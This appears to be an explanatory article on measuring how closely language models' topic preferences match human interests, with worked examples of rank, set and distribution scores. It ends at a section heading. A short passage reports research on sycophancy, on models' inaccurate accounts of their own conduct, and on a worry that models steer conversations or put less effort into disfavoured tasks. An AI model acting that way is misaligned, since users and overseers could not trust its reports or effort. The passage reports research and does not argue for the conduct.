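# Comparing language models' topic preferences with human interests: measures, evidence and limits

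## What is compared when a model's topics are set against human interests

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. When a prompt leaves the topic open, some models tend to write about programming, others about fiction or religion. People also have subjects they return to, and pollsters, statistical agencies and websites have recorded them for decades. A small body of research, most of it from 2025 and 2026, compares the two to find out whether the topics a model favours are the ones that some group of people cares about.

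The human side of the comparison is usually an interest distribution, which is the share of a group's interest, attention or mentions that falls in each topic category. If 30% of the questions on a website concern health and 5% concern gardening, those shares are part of its users' interest distribution. Some studies have less detailed data, perhaps only a ranking of topics or a yes or no for each.

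Every such study needs a way of getting topics out of a model, a human reference (the survey or behavioural data used for comparison), a category scheme (the list of topics into which the researchers sort both sides), and a score that expresses the comparison as a number. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) studied whether models share the curiosity of people in 18 countries. Their human reference was an archive of Yahoo! Answers, a website where people posted questions for strangers to answer, and they took the number of questions on a topic as a sign of a country's interest in it. Their category scheme was 16 of the site's topics, such as arts and humanities or health. To get topics out of the models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and LLaMA-3-8B, they told each one to speak for a country and rank the 16 topics. The score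 was a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones.

Changing any of the four parts can change the result, even if the model and the people stay the same. Users of Yahoo! Answers were not a random sample of people in their countries. Someone who asks about a rash may be worried rather than curious. The comparison also covers only the topics that had questions from every country. So a low correlation might come from the model, the website or the topic list.

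### From opinions to interests

The approach grew out of work on opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of US adults to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since replaced by newer ones. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options with the distribution of poll respondents' answers, both overall and within 60 demographic groups. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the US public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers closer to that group's, but only modestly.

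Santurkar and colleagues distinguished "representativeness", how closely a model's default answers match a population's, from "steerability", the model's capacity to take on a group's answers when told to. Later studies of topics also use this distinction. Santurkar and colleagues described their dataset as a probe and not a benchmark because a closer match to people is not always better. Matching racist views would be undesirable, for example, and no model can match both political parties on abortion.

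That study groups its questions into 23 coarse and 40 fine topic categories, but it measures what people think about a topic such as guns, while a study of interests measures how much attention they give it. Two people can hold opposite views on gun control and both think about it for an hour a week, or they can agree completely although only one of them ever thinks about it. The political science site Good Authority describes a personally important issue as one that people think about more often and seek out more information on, which is much closer to interest than to opinion. A model could therefore reproduce a group's opinion on every survey question and still, when choosing its own topics, write about things the group finds dull.

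Answers to a survey question often have an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all", and Santurkar and colleagues chose a distance measure that treats neighbouring answers as closer than widely separated ones. Topics have no agreed order, so studies of interests mostly use scores that ignore similarity between categories. Under these scores, if people prefer physics, a model that writes about chemistry does no better than one that writes about an unrelated topic.

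### Three questions that the same model can answer differently

A model's "topics" can mean the topics it produces by default, the ones it says people like, or the ones it produces when told to be one of those people. Studies switch between these meanings more often than they should, and the switch is easy to miss because the prompts look similar.

The prompt used to measure a model's default topics should not suggest any topic. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, had sixteen open models continue fragments such as "Actually,". They left out the chat template, the formatting that marks a text as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Llama models wrote literary text most often (9.1% of outputs), while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote mostly about programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%). With the chat template, the models often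 produced no topic and replied with a question about what the user had in mind. In later sections, "prior" means such a default, averaged over a stated set of neutral prompts.

*Open Character Training* (2025) prints a reply from Llama 3.1 8B to the question "What's your favorite thing to talk about with humans?" The reply disclaims any personal preferences and then lists popular topics that people enjoy discussing with the model, including hobbies, travel, language and philosophy. It would be a mistake to record that list as the model's preferences, because it is the model's account of what its users like.

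To make a model imitate human interests, researchers use a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a person of a given country or background. Borah and colleagues began their prompt with "You are representing the cultural perspective", followed by the name of a country, and then told the model to "rank these TOPICS from MOST to LEAST preferred based on curiosity". Across countries, the models, which included two versions of Llama 3, tended to favour family and relationships, and music and entertainment.

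So Llama models yield literature, or hobbies and travel, or family and music, depending on the prompt. This is only an illustration, since the three studies used different versions of Llama and different category schemes. Research on opinions offers stricter evidence, because researchers have held the model and the questions fixed. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared asking a model to state how a group's answers divide with asking it to write a series of individual answers, as if drawing members from the group. The stated division was usually closer to the truth. The paper calls this difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap", and it was larger for some models, particularly Llama 3 and Anthropic models, than for OpenAI's.

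The gap persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models still describe a population more accurately than they simulate it, although models that do one well tend to do the other well too. Centaur-70B, a model built for behavioural science, was an exception, ranking second at simulating and last at describing. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compared the distribution a model states for a group with the probabilities behind its own answers. For a large fraction of questions, the two differed even in which answer was most likely. All of this evidence concerns survey answers, so the size of the gap for topics is still unknown, but there is no obvious reason why it should vanish.

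What a model says it likes may not predict what it writes about by default. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned evolution more than any other topic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own conduct with that conduct, and found an average correlation of 0.04, which is close to zero, with direct questions and 0.22 with the best of the indirect questions. These tests covered behaviour such as sycophancy, where the true answer is unflattering, so models may well describe their favourite topics more accurately than their faults.

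Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies that distinction to language models, and Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, took it further by making models carry out the tasks they chose. They also gave 20 models "free time" to write 20 essays each on any topic. Memory was the most common theme (38 of the 400 essays), followed by attention (28). The same models behaved quite differently once they had web search and a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. When choosing between real questions from Quora, the models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. These results suggest that even a model's default preferences depend on what it is free to do. Wang and colleagues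 collected no human baseline, so their study lacks one of the four parts and cannot show whether any of these preferences resembles ours.

### What the human side measures

Human references come in several kinds, and they do not measure the same thing either.

*Stated interest* is the simplest measure of human interest. The Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, a long-running US survey, asks "Do you like to listen to" each of 17 kinds of music. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the 2012 answers as its human reference. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes and can do so for all 17 kinds, and the answers don't distinguish someone who loves opera from someone who doesn't mind it.

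*Time spent* is harder to inflate. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people during 2025 and asked each about the previous day, activity by activity, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. Watching television took 2.6 hours of the average day, half of all leisure time. Reading took about a tenth as long, according to the bureau's *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). But the survey counts only the main activity, so listening to a podcast while washing up is recorded only as washing up. It also doesn't record whether people watched football or a documentary on whales, which researchers need to know to study topics.

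*Questions asked* come closer to topics, which is why Borah and colleagues used them. Messages to chatbots are a newer source of the same kind. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reports the topics of ChatGPT messages up to September 2026, but it covers only accounts that individuals manage themselves, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. A more basic problem is that people ask about what they don't know or need done, so a lifelong football fan may never ask anyone about football.

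Political surveys measure *importance*, for which question wording matters most. Since 1935 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words and coders sort the answers into categories, so the results look like a distribution of interests. In March 2026, 3% of respondents in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table named healthcare. *Americans say keeping up with key news topics is crucial* (Wang, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that in the same month 82% of US adults called it extremely or very important for people to stay informed about the healthcare system. A model that put healthcare at the top of its list would match Pew's ratings but not Gallup's results. The surveys are consistent, because Pew's respondents could rate every topic as important while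 Gallup's had to name the most important problem.

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien objected to the Gallup question partly because it makes people pick one issue. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), he argued that it mixes how much an issue matters to someone with how far current conditions are from what that person wants. The answer reflects the product of the two, and people name only the issue with the largest product, so an issue that matters a great deal to them goes unmentioned if it is going well. As an invented example, suppose a voter gives healthcare an importance of 0.5 and immigration 0.3, and the voter's dissatisfaction is 2 for healthcare and 4 for immigration. The products are 1.0 and 1.2, so the voter names immigration, even though healthcare matters more to them. If dissatisfaction with immigration falls to 3, its product falls to 0.9 and the voter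 names healthcare instead, although nothing about healthcare has changed.

Wlezien's data support this. Between 1973 and 2000, Americans named economic problems more often when economic indicators worsened, and foreign ones more often when dislike of Russia rose. Replacing "problem" with "issue" fixes little. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found very similar answers to the two versions in British data. Other rewordings do change the answers. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about global warming and the environment with a new version of the question. Velez (2024), in *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys*, asked 820 Americans in September 2023 how important issues were "to you personally". The cost of living and the cost of healthcare ranked near the top, and immigration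 and race relations ranked towards the bottom.

The Gallup series also changes quickly. Immigration stood at 14% in March 2026, 8% in May and 12% in July, while mentions of living costs rose from 11% in July to 16% in August. An unchanged model would score differently against each month's table, so a study that uses the series should at least give the month. The question is a reasonable record of what is troubling the country at a given moment, but a poor measure of what people are interested in.

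### Why the match matters

The relevant question depends on how the comparison will be used. An auditor needs to know what a model does by default because, as Kwon and Zou argue, task-specific prompts can hide behaviour that appears when those constraints are removed. Wang and colleagues also worry that a model that favours some tasks might steer conversations towards them or put less effort into others. A chatbot that suggests topics relies on its account of what people like.

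In the most commercial use, a model imitates survey respondents. A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a model generates under persona prompts. Ma and colleagues report that survey companies, including Qualtrics and Verasight, have begun experimental "synthetic panels" built this way. Models are attractive for this because they answer long questionnaires quickly and cheaply. To test the idea on musical taste, Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the age, sex, race, education, income and type of neighbourhood of 9,249 real respondents, and generated 60 artificial answers for each. The artificial respondents reported liking more music than the real ones did, so a concert promoter who relied on such a panel would overestimate demand.

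Ma and colleagues also point out that people taking ordinary surveys now often use chatbots to answer them. Human reference data from recent years may therefore contain some of the model output that researchers want to compare with it.

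## How overlap, rank correlation and distance scores work

Two researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same human reference and model outputs if they choose different scores. Suppose a labeller, the person or model that assigns texts to categories, has sorted a group's interests and a model's outputs into six topics.

| Topic | Human share | Model share | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
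| Food | 0.27 | 0.12 | 1 | 4 |
| Music | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2 | 6 |
| Film | 0.18 | 0.34 | 3 | 1 |
| Health | 0.15 | 0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| Biology | 0.14 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
| Physics | 0.06 | 0.15 | 6 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation for these data is −0.20 and Kendall's is −0.07, so researchers who reported either would conclude that the model does not share the group's interests. The Jaccard similarity of the two top-three lists is 0.20. But the overlap coefficient is 0.60, cosine similarity is 0.75, and 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.87, which would look like a good match in an abstract. All six figures are correct, but they describe different properties of the same data, and a reader who sees only one can't work out the others.

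### Sets of favourite topics

Top-k overlap, one of the simplest scores, is the number of categories that two lists of favourites share among their first k. The people's top three topics are food, music and film, and the model's are film, health and physics, so the top-3 overlap is 1. Researchers often divide the overlap by k, which gives 1/3 here and keeps the score between 0 and 1 for any k.

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared categories by the number that appear on at least one list:

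$$J(H,M)=\frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|}$$

H is the set of topics on the human list and M is the set on the model's list. Five topics appear on at least one of the top-three lists and only film appears on both, so J = 1/5 = 0.20. The score ranges from 0 for lists with no topics in common to 1 for identical sets, but it doesn't rise evenly. Top-three lists that share zero, one, two or three topics score 0, 0.20, 0.50 and 1 respectively.

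The choice of k can change the result a good deal:

| k | Shared topics | Shared topics ÷ k | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The Jaccard similarity triples when the lists grow from three topics to four, because the people's fourth topic, health, was already on the model's list, and the model's fourth, food, was already on the people's. Part of the rise is unavoidable, because two lists of four topics drawn from the same six must share at least two. A researcher who chose k after seeing this table could report either a low or a high similarity, so a study should fix k in advance or report the similarity for every k.

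Jaccard similarity also falls when one list is longer than the other. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), which compares the web pages that AI search engines cite, therefore also reports containment, the number of shared items divided by the length of the shorter list. If a survey names three favourite topics and a model names ten that include all three, Jaccard similarity is 0.30 and containment is 1. Mean containment for the search engines was only 0.021, so they were citing mostly different pages. Some authors call containment the "overlap coefficient", but that name is also used for a different score that compares shares.

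Set scores don't reflect the order of topics within a list. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) pointed out in *Comparing Top k Lists* that two top-ten lists with the same items in reverse order would count as "very close". They suggested comparing the lists at every depth from 1 to k and combining the results, an idea that rank-biased overlap also uses. Set scores also leave out how much interest each topic gets. Food, with 27% of the people's interest, counts no more than film, with 18%, and health, with 15%, doesn't count until k reaches 4.

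### Rank correlation

A rank correlation uses the whole order. For Spearman's rho, a researcher replaces each share by its rank and computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. When there are no ties, this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of categories and d is the difference between a category's two ranks. The differences in the example are −3 for food, −4 for music, 2 for film, 2 for health, 0 for biology and 3 for physics. Their squares add up to 42, so ρ = 1 − 252/210 = −0.20.

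The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed an alternative based on pairs (Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*). A pair of topics is concordant if both sides put the same one first and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six topics make 15 pairs. Food and music are a concordant pair because the people and the model both prefer food. Food and film are a discordant pair because the people prefer food and the model prefers film. Seven pairs are concordant and eight are discordant, so τ = (7 − 8)/15 ≈ −0.07. Fagin and colleagues note that the number of discordant pairs, D, is also the number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one order into the other. That is eight swaps here, and a complete reversal would take 15.

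Both coefficients run from −1 to 1, and Spearman's is further from zero here because it squares the differences in rank. Music drops from second place to last, which contributes 16 of the total of 42. In Kendall's coefficient, music is in four of the eight discordant pairs, which all count equally.

Swapping the bottom two topics lowers both coefficients as much as swapping the top two, which is odd if the purpose is to find out what people care about most. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' answers, corrects this with a weighted version of Kendall's tau. Each pair's weight is 1/(r₁ + r₂ + 2), where r₁ and r₂ are the two topics' positions in the reference list, counted from 0. In a list of six topics, the top pair gets a weight of 1/3 and the bottom pair gets 1/11. The weighting makes little difference in the example, where the weighted coefficient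 is −0.09.

Rank correlations ignore how much larger one topic's share is than another's. A second invented model gives food 0.67, music 0.09, film 0.08, health 0.07, biology 0.06 and physics 0.03. These shares are in the same order as the people's, so both rank correlations are 1, even though food makes up two thirds of the model's output and only about a quarter of the people's interest. A model with almost equal shares would also have a rank correlation of 1 if its shares were in that order.

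The opposite problem is that a tiny difference in shares can count as a full difference in rank. The original model gives biology 0.05 and music 0.04. If one output in a hundred moved from biology to music, the two would change places, and Kendall's coefficient would change sign:

| Model's share of music | Model's share of biology | Spearman | Kendall | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
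| 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| 0.045 | 0.045 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

A change of this size could easily occur between runs with a few hundred outputs per model, so a rank correlation over a handful of topics needs an error margin before anyone interprets its sign.

### Ties

The middle row of that table contains a tie, and ties are common in this kind of data. A model may never write about several of the categories, so they all tie at zero. Rounding to whole percentages, as in Gallup's published tables, produces more ties, and a survey that records only yes or no produces a great many.

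To compute Spearman's coefficient with ties, researchers usually give tied topics the average of the ranks they occupy. Music and biology tie for fifth and sixth place, so both get 5.5. The short formula is not exact when there are ties, so researchers have to compute the correlation of the ranks directly. This gives −0.12, while the short formula would give −0.10.

In Kendall's coefficient a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but there are two views of the denominator. Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, compared two earlier approaches, and his name is now attached to both versions. The version called τ_a keeps the full number of pairs, N = n(n−1)/2. The version called τ_b removes tied pairs:

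$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_H)(N-T_M)}}$$

T_H is the number of pairs tied in the human ranking, and T_M is the number tied in the model's. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) explains how τ_a and τ_b differ. τ_a is the average result of breaking the ties at random, and statisticians proposed it for measuring accuracy against a reference ranking. τ_b corrects for the information lost in the ties and suits comparisons where neither ranking is the reference.

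The choice matters when the human data are coarse. Suppose the survey found only that people like food, music and film and don't like the other three topics. Six of the 15 pairs are then tied on the human side. A model that ranked all six topics in the people's true order would get the other nine pairs right, but its τ_a would be 9/15 = 0.60, its τ_b would be 9/√(9 × 15) = 0.77 and its Spearman correlation would be 0.88. These moderate-looking scores are the highest that a ranking without ties can get. τ_b can reach 1 only if the model's ranking has the same ties.

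Distances can handle ties with an explicit penalty. *Partial rankings* (2018) describes a version of Kendall's count in which a reversed pair adds 1 to the distance and a pair tied in only one of the rankings adds an amount between 0 and 1. With a penalty of ½, the middle row of the table above has a distance of 7.5, midway between the neighbouring rows' distances of 8 and 7, which seems fair.

The worst way to handle ties is to let the software break them arbitrarily. Search engineers sometimes break ties by document number, and Corsi and Urbano found that this inflates agreement because the tied items then appear in the same artificial order in both rankings. A spreadsheet that sorts tied topics alphabetically for both the people and the model will inflate agreement in the same way.

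### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the lists and still works when they are incomplete. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for search results, where two engines may return different pages and nobody sees the end of either list. Ordinary Kendall and Spearman coefficients require both lists to contain the same items, so *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses rank-biased overlap as an alternative.

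The calculation starts from the agreement at each depth d, written A_d, which is the number of topics that the two top-d lists share, divided by d. These are the values in the third column of the table of k above. The score is a weighted average of them:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

The parameter p, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1. It is the probability that an imagined reader, after comparing the items at one depth, goes on to the next. The reader gets to depth 1/(1−p) on average, so p = 0.9 corresponds to ten items. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (2026) starts from a target depth d and sets p = 1 − 1/d, which gives 0.99 for a top 100.

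For the six topics with p = 0.9, the weighted agreements are zero at depths 1 and 2 and 0.027, 0.055, 0.052 and 0.059 at depths 3 to 6, for a total of 0.19. The sum continues to infinity, and agreement stays at 1 beyond depth 6 because both lists already contain all six topics. Those further depths have a combined weight of 0.9⁶ = 0.53, which raises the score to 0.72.

Published studies treat this remainder differently. *GUDA* (2026), which estimates how much each group of training images influenced a generated picture, stops the sum at the end of the list. With 16 artistic styles and p = 0.9, the paper gives the maximum as 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.815, so its own method's score of 0.446 is out of 0.815, not 1. With six topics, the maximum would be only 0.47. The example scores 0.19 if the sum stops at six, 0.41 as a fraction of the maximum, and 0.72 if the sum continues. *Don't Measure Once* (2026),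 a study of how visible brands are in AI search, calls the stopped sum a conservative lower bound because unseen items could only add to it. That is right for search results, but a complete list of six topics has no unseen items, so stopping the sum gives even a perfect match a low score.

If the sum continues, a completely reversed list of six topics still scores 0.68 at p = 0.9. All possible scores lie between 0.68 and 1, so the example's 0.72 is close to the worst. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) observes that rank-biased overlap is not technically a correlation, because reversing a list does not produce a fixed minimum.

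A lower persistence (p) helps. With p = 2/3, which corresponds to a depth of three topics, reversed lists score 0.23 and the example scores 0.31. The popular value of 0.9 comes from work with long lists of search results, and there is little reason to use it for six topics, or even 16. Any study that reports rank-biased overlap should state p and how it handled the end of the list.

Ties also affect this score, mainly near the top. Corsi and Urbano describe three ways to handle them. If tied topics are equal, they can all share the top rank of their group. If their order is unknown, one can average the score over every possible order, or average it and also correct for the lost information, as τ_b does. With p = 0.9, they found that the choice of treatment changed the score by more than 0.01 in about 12% of comparisons between real search rankings, and in roughly 70% of comparisons between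 shorter artificial rankings where ties were more common. In the example, the tie between music and biology is too far down the list to matter much. Averaging over the possible orders leaves the score unchanged because the people's top five contains both topics. The other two treatments raise it by less than 0.01.

### When only the top of each list is known

Many reports publish only a top three or top ten, and how a researcher handles the missing topics can change the score more than the choice of model does. If only the top four topics are available, the lists share food, film and health. Ranking only those three gives a Spearman correlation of −0.50, compared with −0.20 for the full data. The top-three lists share only film, so this method can't produce a correlation for them. Treating every missing topic as tied for last place gives −0.35 for the top-three lists.

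Fagin and colleagues proposed a more careful count for truncated lists. In the example, five topics appear on at least one top-three list, which makes ten pairs. The order of some pairs can be inferred even though neither list is complete. Food is only on the people's list and health is only on the model's, so the people must prefer food and the model must prefer health. Four pairs are discordant in this way. Two more are discordant because the people rank food and music above film, while the model's list includes film but not food or music. The people and the model both place film ahead of health and physics, so they agree on those two pairs.

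The remaining pairs are food and music, and health and physics. Both topics in each pair are on one list and neither is on the other, so one side's preference between them is unknown. Fagin and colleagues give each such pair a penalty between 0 and 1. The distance is 6 with an optimistic penalty of 0, and 7 with a neutral penalty of ½. The full data show that the two sides order both pairs the same way, so 6 is correct, but readers couldn't tell that from the published lists.

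Rank-biased overlap can put limits on the uncertainty, which is its main advantage here. Webber and colleagues give a minimum, a maximum and an extrapolated score that assumes the agreement seen so far will continue. For the top-three lists with p = 0.9, the minimum is 0.11 and the maximum is 0.74. The extrapolated score is 0.27, because one topic in three matched at the last visible depth. The complete lists score 0.72, so 0.27 alone would be far too low, but reporting the limits would at least show how uncertain the score is. With p = 2/3, the limits narrow to 0.10 and 0.32.

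### Comparing shares

If both sides have shares and not just ranks, a score can use the size of the differences. The overlap coefficient adds up the part of each category that the two distributions have in common:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\sum_i \min(h_i,m_i)=1-\tfrac12\sum_i|h_i-m_i|$$

Here h is the human share and m the model's. The smaller of the two shares is 0.12 for food, 0.04 for music, 0.18 for film, 0.15 for health, 0.05 for biology and 0.06 for physics, which gives an overlap of 0.60. Overlap ranges from 0, when the people and the model have no topics in common, to 1, when their distributions are identical. It is easy to explain, because a score of 0.60 means that 40% of the model's output would have to move to other topics to match the people's interests. It doesn't show which topics differ, or whether the 40% comes from one large difference or many small ones.

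The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, a = (h + m)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\log_2\frac{h_i}{a_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i m_i\log_2\frac{m_i}{a_i}$$

If a category's share is zero on one side, it adds nothing to that side's sum. For music, the average share is 0.12, and the contribution is ½ × 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.12) + ½ × 0.04 × log₂(0.04/0.12) = 0.074 − 0.032 = 0.042. The other five contributions are 0.021 for food, 0.018 each for film and health, 0.016 for biology and 0.014 for physics. The total is 0.13, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.87.

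Music contributes more than twice as much to the divergence as film, although both have a gap of 16 percentage points, because the divergence depends on the ratio between the two shares. The people's share of music is five times the model's, while the model's share of film is less than twice the people's. The divergence is therefore useful for detecting that a model neglects a minority interest, which would lower the overlap coefficient by only a few percentage points.

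The overlap coefficient is 0.60 and 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.87 because they measure in different ways how well a single topic identifies its source. Suppose a topic is drawn with equal probability from the people or from the model, and a statistician guesses which. With these shares, the best guesser would be right 70% of the time, and the overlap coefficient is twice the 30% error rate. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information, in bits, that the topic gives about its source. Here it is 0.13, and identifying the source with certainty would take 1 bit. For modest gaps between the shares, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. If the model closed half of every gap in the example, the overlap coefficient would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, and the divergence would fall from 0.13 to 0.03. As a result, 1 minus the divergence is close to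 1 for almost any two distributions with broadly similar topics.

Kwon and Zou used this version of the score to compare models. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, two sizes of the same OpenAI model, scored 0.94. Kwon and Zou also split their neutral prompts randomly into two halves, and the topics of a model family's outputs diverged by an average of 0.064 between the halves. They used many more categories than the 0.87 score is based on, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 0.87 is further from a perfect match than it sounds.

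The result also depends on the software. Some programs use natural logarithms, which lowers the example's divergence to 0.09, and some return the square root, which is 0.36. Subtracting each from 1 gives 0.91 and 0.64, so researchers have to report which version they used.

Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_i(h_i-m_i)^2$$

The squared gaps in the example add up to 0.1124, and dividing by six gives 0.019. The square root, 0.137, is easier to interpret: a typical gap is about 14 percentage points. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones with the same total. For shares across n categories, the mean squared gap runs from 0 to 2/n. It therefore tends to shrink as the categories get finer, so values from schemes of different granularity aren't comparable.

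### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Cosine similarity treats each set of shares as an arrow in a space with one dimension per category, and measures the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(h,m)=\frac{\sum_i h_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}}$$

In the example, the products of the shares add up to 0.1626 and the two lengths are 0.437 and 0.497, so the cosine is 0.75. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but shares are never negative, so here it cannot fall below 0, and it equals 0 only if the people and the model have no category in common. Two groups that both pay some attention to every topic will score well above 0 whatever their preferences. A model with no preferences, which gave each of the six topics one sixth of its output, would have a cosine of 0.93 with the people in the example. Whether a cosine counts as good therefore depends on what chance would produce.

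The Pearson correlation has the same formula with one change, which is that the average share is first subtracted from every value:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\frac1n)(m_i-\frac1n)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\frac1n)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\frac1n)^2}}$$

With six categories, the average share is 1/6. Subtracting it from each share removes the attention common to all categories and leaves only the preferences. The example's score drops from 0.75 to −0.09, in line with the rank correlations. For the model with equal shares, the subtraction leaves only zeros, so the coefficient is undefined. The Pearson correlation also ignores the strength of preferences, since scaling all of a model's preferences by the same factor does not change it. A model with only faint preferences could therefore score 1.

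Pearson correlation and cosine similarity can both depend almost entirely on one big category. MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Authenticity*, compared what survey respondents in nine countries consider most important in their culture with what Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku mention when describing those countries. They sorted both into 11 facets, such as cuisine and sports, and compared them using Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and mean squared error. Architecture and physical spaces received 45% of the human mentions on average, and customs came second with 14%. In that average profile, architecture alone accounts for about 83% of the variation across facets, so the Pearson correlation mostly depends on whether a model also mentions architecture more than anything else. A model that mentioned all 11 facets equally often would have a cosine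 similarity of about 0.59 with the same profile.

MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues say that cosine similarity shows whether the relative hierarchy of facets is preserved. In the six-topic example, however, the cosine is 0.75 even though the hierarchy is, if anything, slightly reversed. They also found that the three models' errors correlate at about 0.97 and conclude that the models share a systematic bias. That may be true, but some of the correlation comes from how the errors are calculated. Each error is the model's share minus the human share, so all three sets of errors contain the same human figures, including the very large value for architecture. Three models with quite different but fairly even profiles would therefore also appear to make the same mistakes.

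### Choosing a score

The second invented model, with 67% of its output on food, makes the disagreement plain when it stands next to the original one:

| Score | Original model | Food-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Top-3 Jaccard similarity | 0.20 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap (p = 2/3) | 0.31 | 1 |
| Spearman | −0.20 | 1 |
| Kendall | −0.07 | 1 |
| Pearson | −0.09 | 0.78 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.75 | 0.78 |
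| 1 minus Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean squared error (lower is closer) | 0.019 | 0.033 |

The food-heavy model matches perfectly on the rank and set scores, while the original model fails on them. The two models have the same overlap coefficient and nearly the same cosine similarity and Jensen–Shannon divergence. The original model has the lower mean squared error because its mistakes are spread over six topics instead of concentrated in one. Which model is preferable depends on the use. A designer who wants a menu of suggested topics in a sensible order would choose the food-heavy model. A market researcher who wants to know how much time people give to each topic would find both models poor, but could learn this only from a score that uses shares.

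The available data may determine which scores can be used. Borah and colleagues asked their models to rank topics, and rankings contain no shares, so only set and rank scores apply to the models' answers. When shares are available for both models and humans, reporting a rank correlation alongside a score for shares takes little extra work, and a large difference between the two is a reason to look at the individual topics.

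| Question | Score | Range | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many favourite topics do the two lists share? | Top-k overlap | 0 to k | Order, size and everything below rank k |
| What fraction of all the favourites named are on both lists? | Jaccard similarity | 0 to 1 | Order and size; it also falls when the lists differ in length |
| Do the lists agree near the top, even if they are incomplete? | Rank-biased overlap | 0 to 1, but much narrower for short complete lists | Size; the result depends heavily on p |
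| Is the whole order similar? | Spearman's rho | −1 to 1 | Size; near-ties can change it |
| For how many pairs of topics do the people and the model prefer the same one? | Kendall's τ_b | −1 to 1, but less when only one side has ties | Size; near-ties can change it |
| How much of the model's output would have to change topic? | Overlap coefficient | 0 to 1 | Order, and which topics are wrong |
| How much does one topic reveal about whether it came from the people or the model? | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms | Order; small gaps almost disappear |
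| Does the model give extra attention to the topics that people do? | Pearson correlation | −1 to 1 | How strong the preferences are; one big category can dominate |
| Are the two sets of shares roughly proportional? | Cosine similarity | 0 to 1 for shares | Differences in preference that shared attention to everything hides |
| How large are the gaps, with large ones counting most? | Mean squared error | 0 to 2/n | Order; values are not comparable across category schemes |

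## What score counts as a match: chance, sampling error and agreement among people

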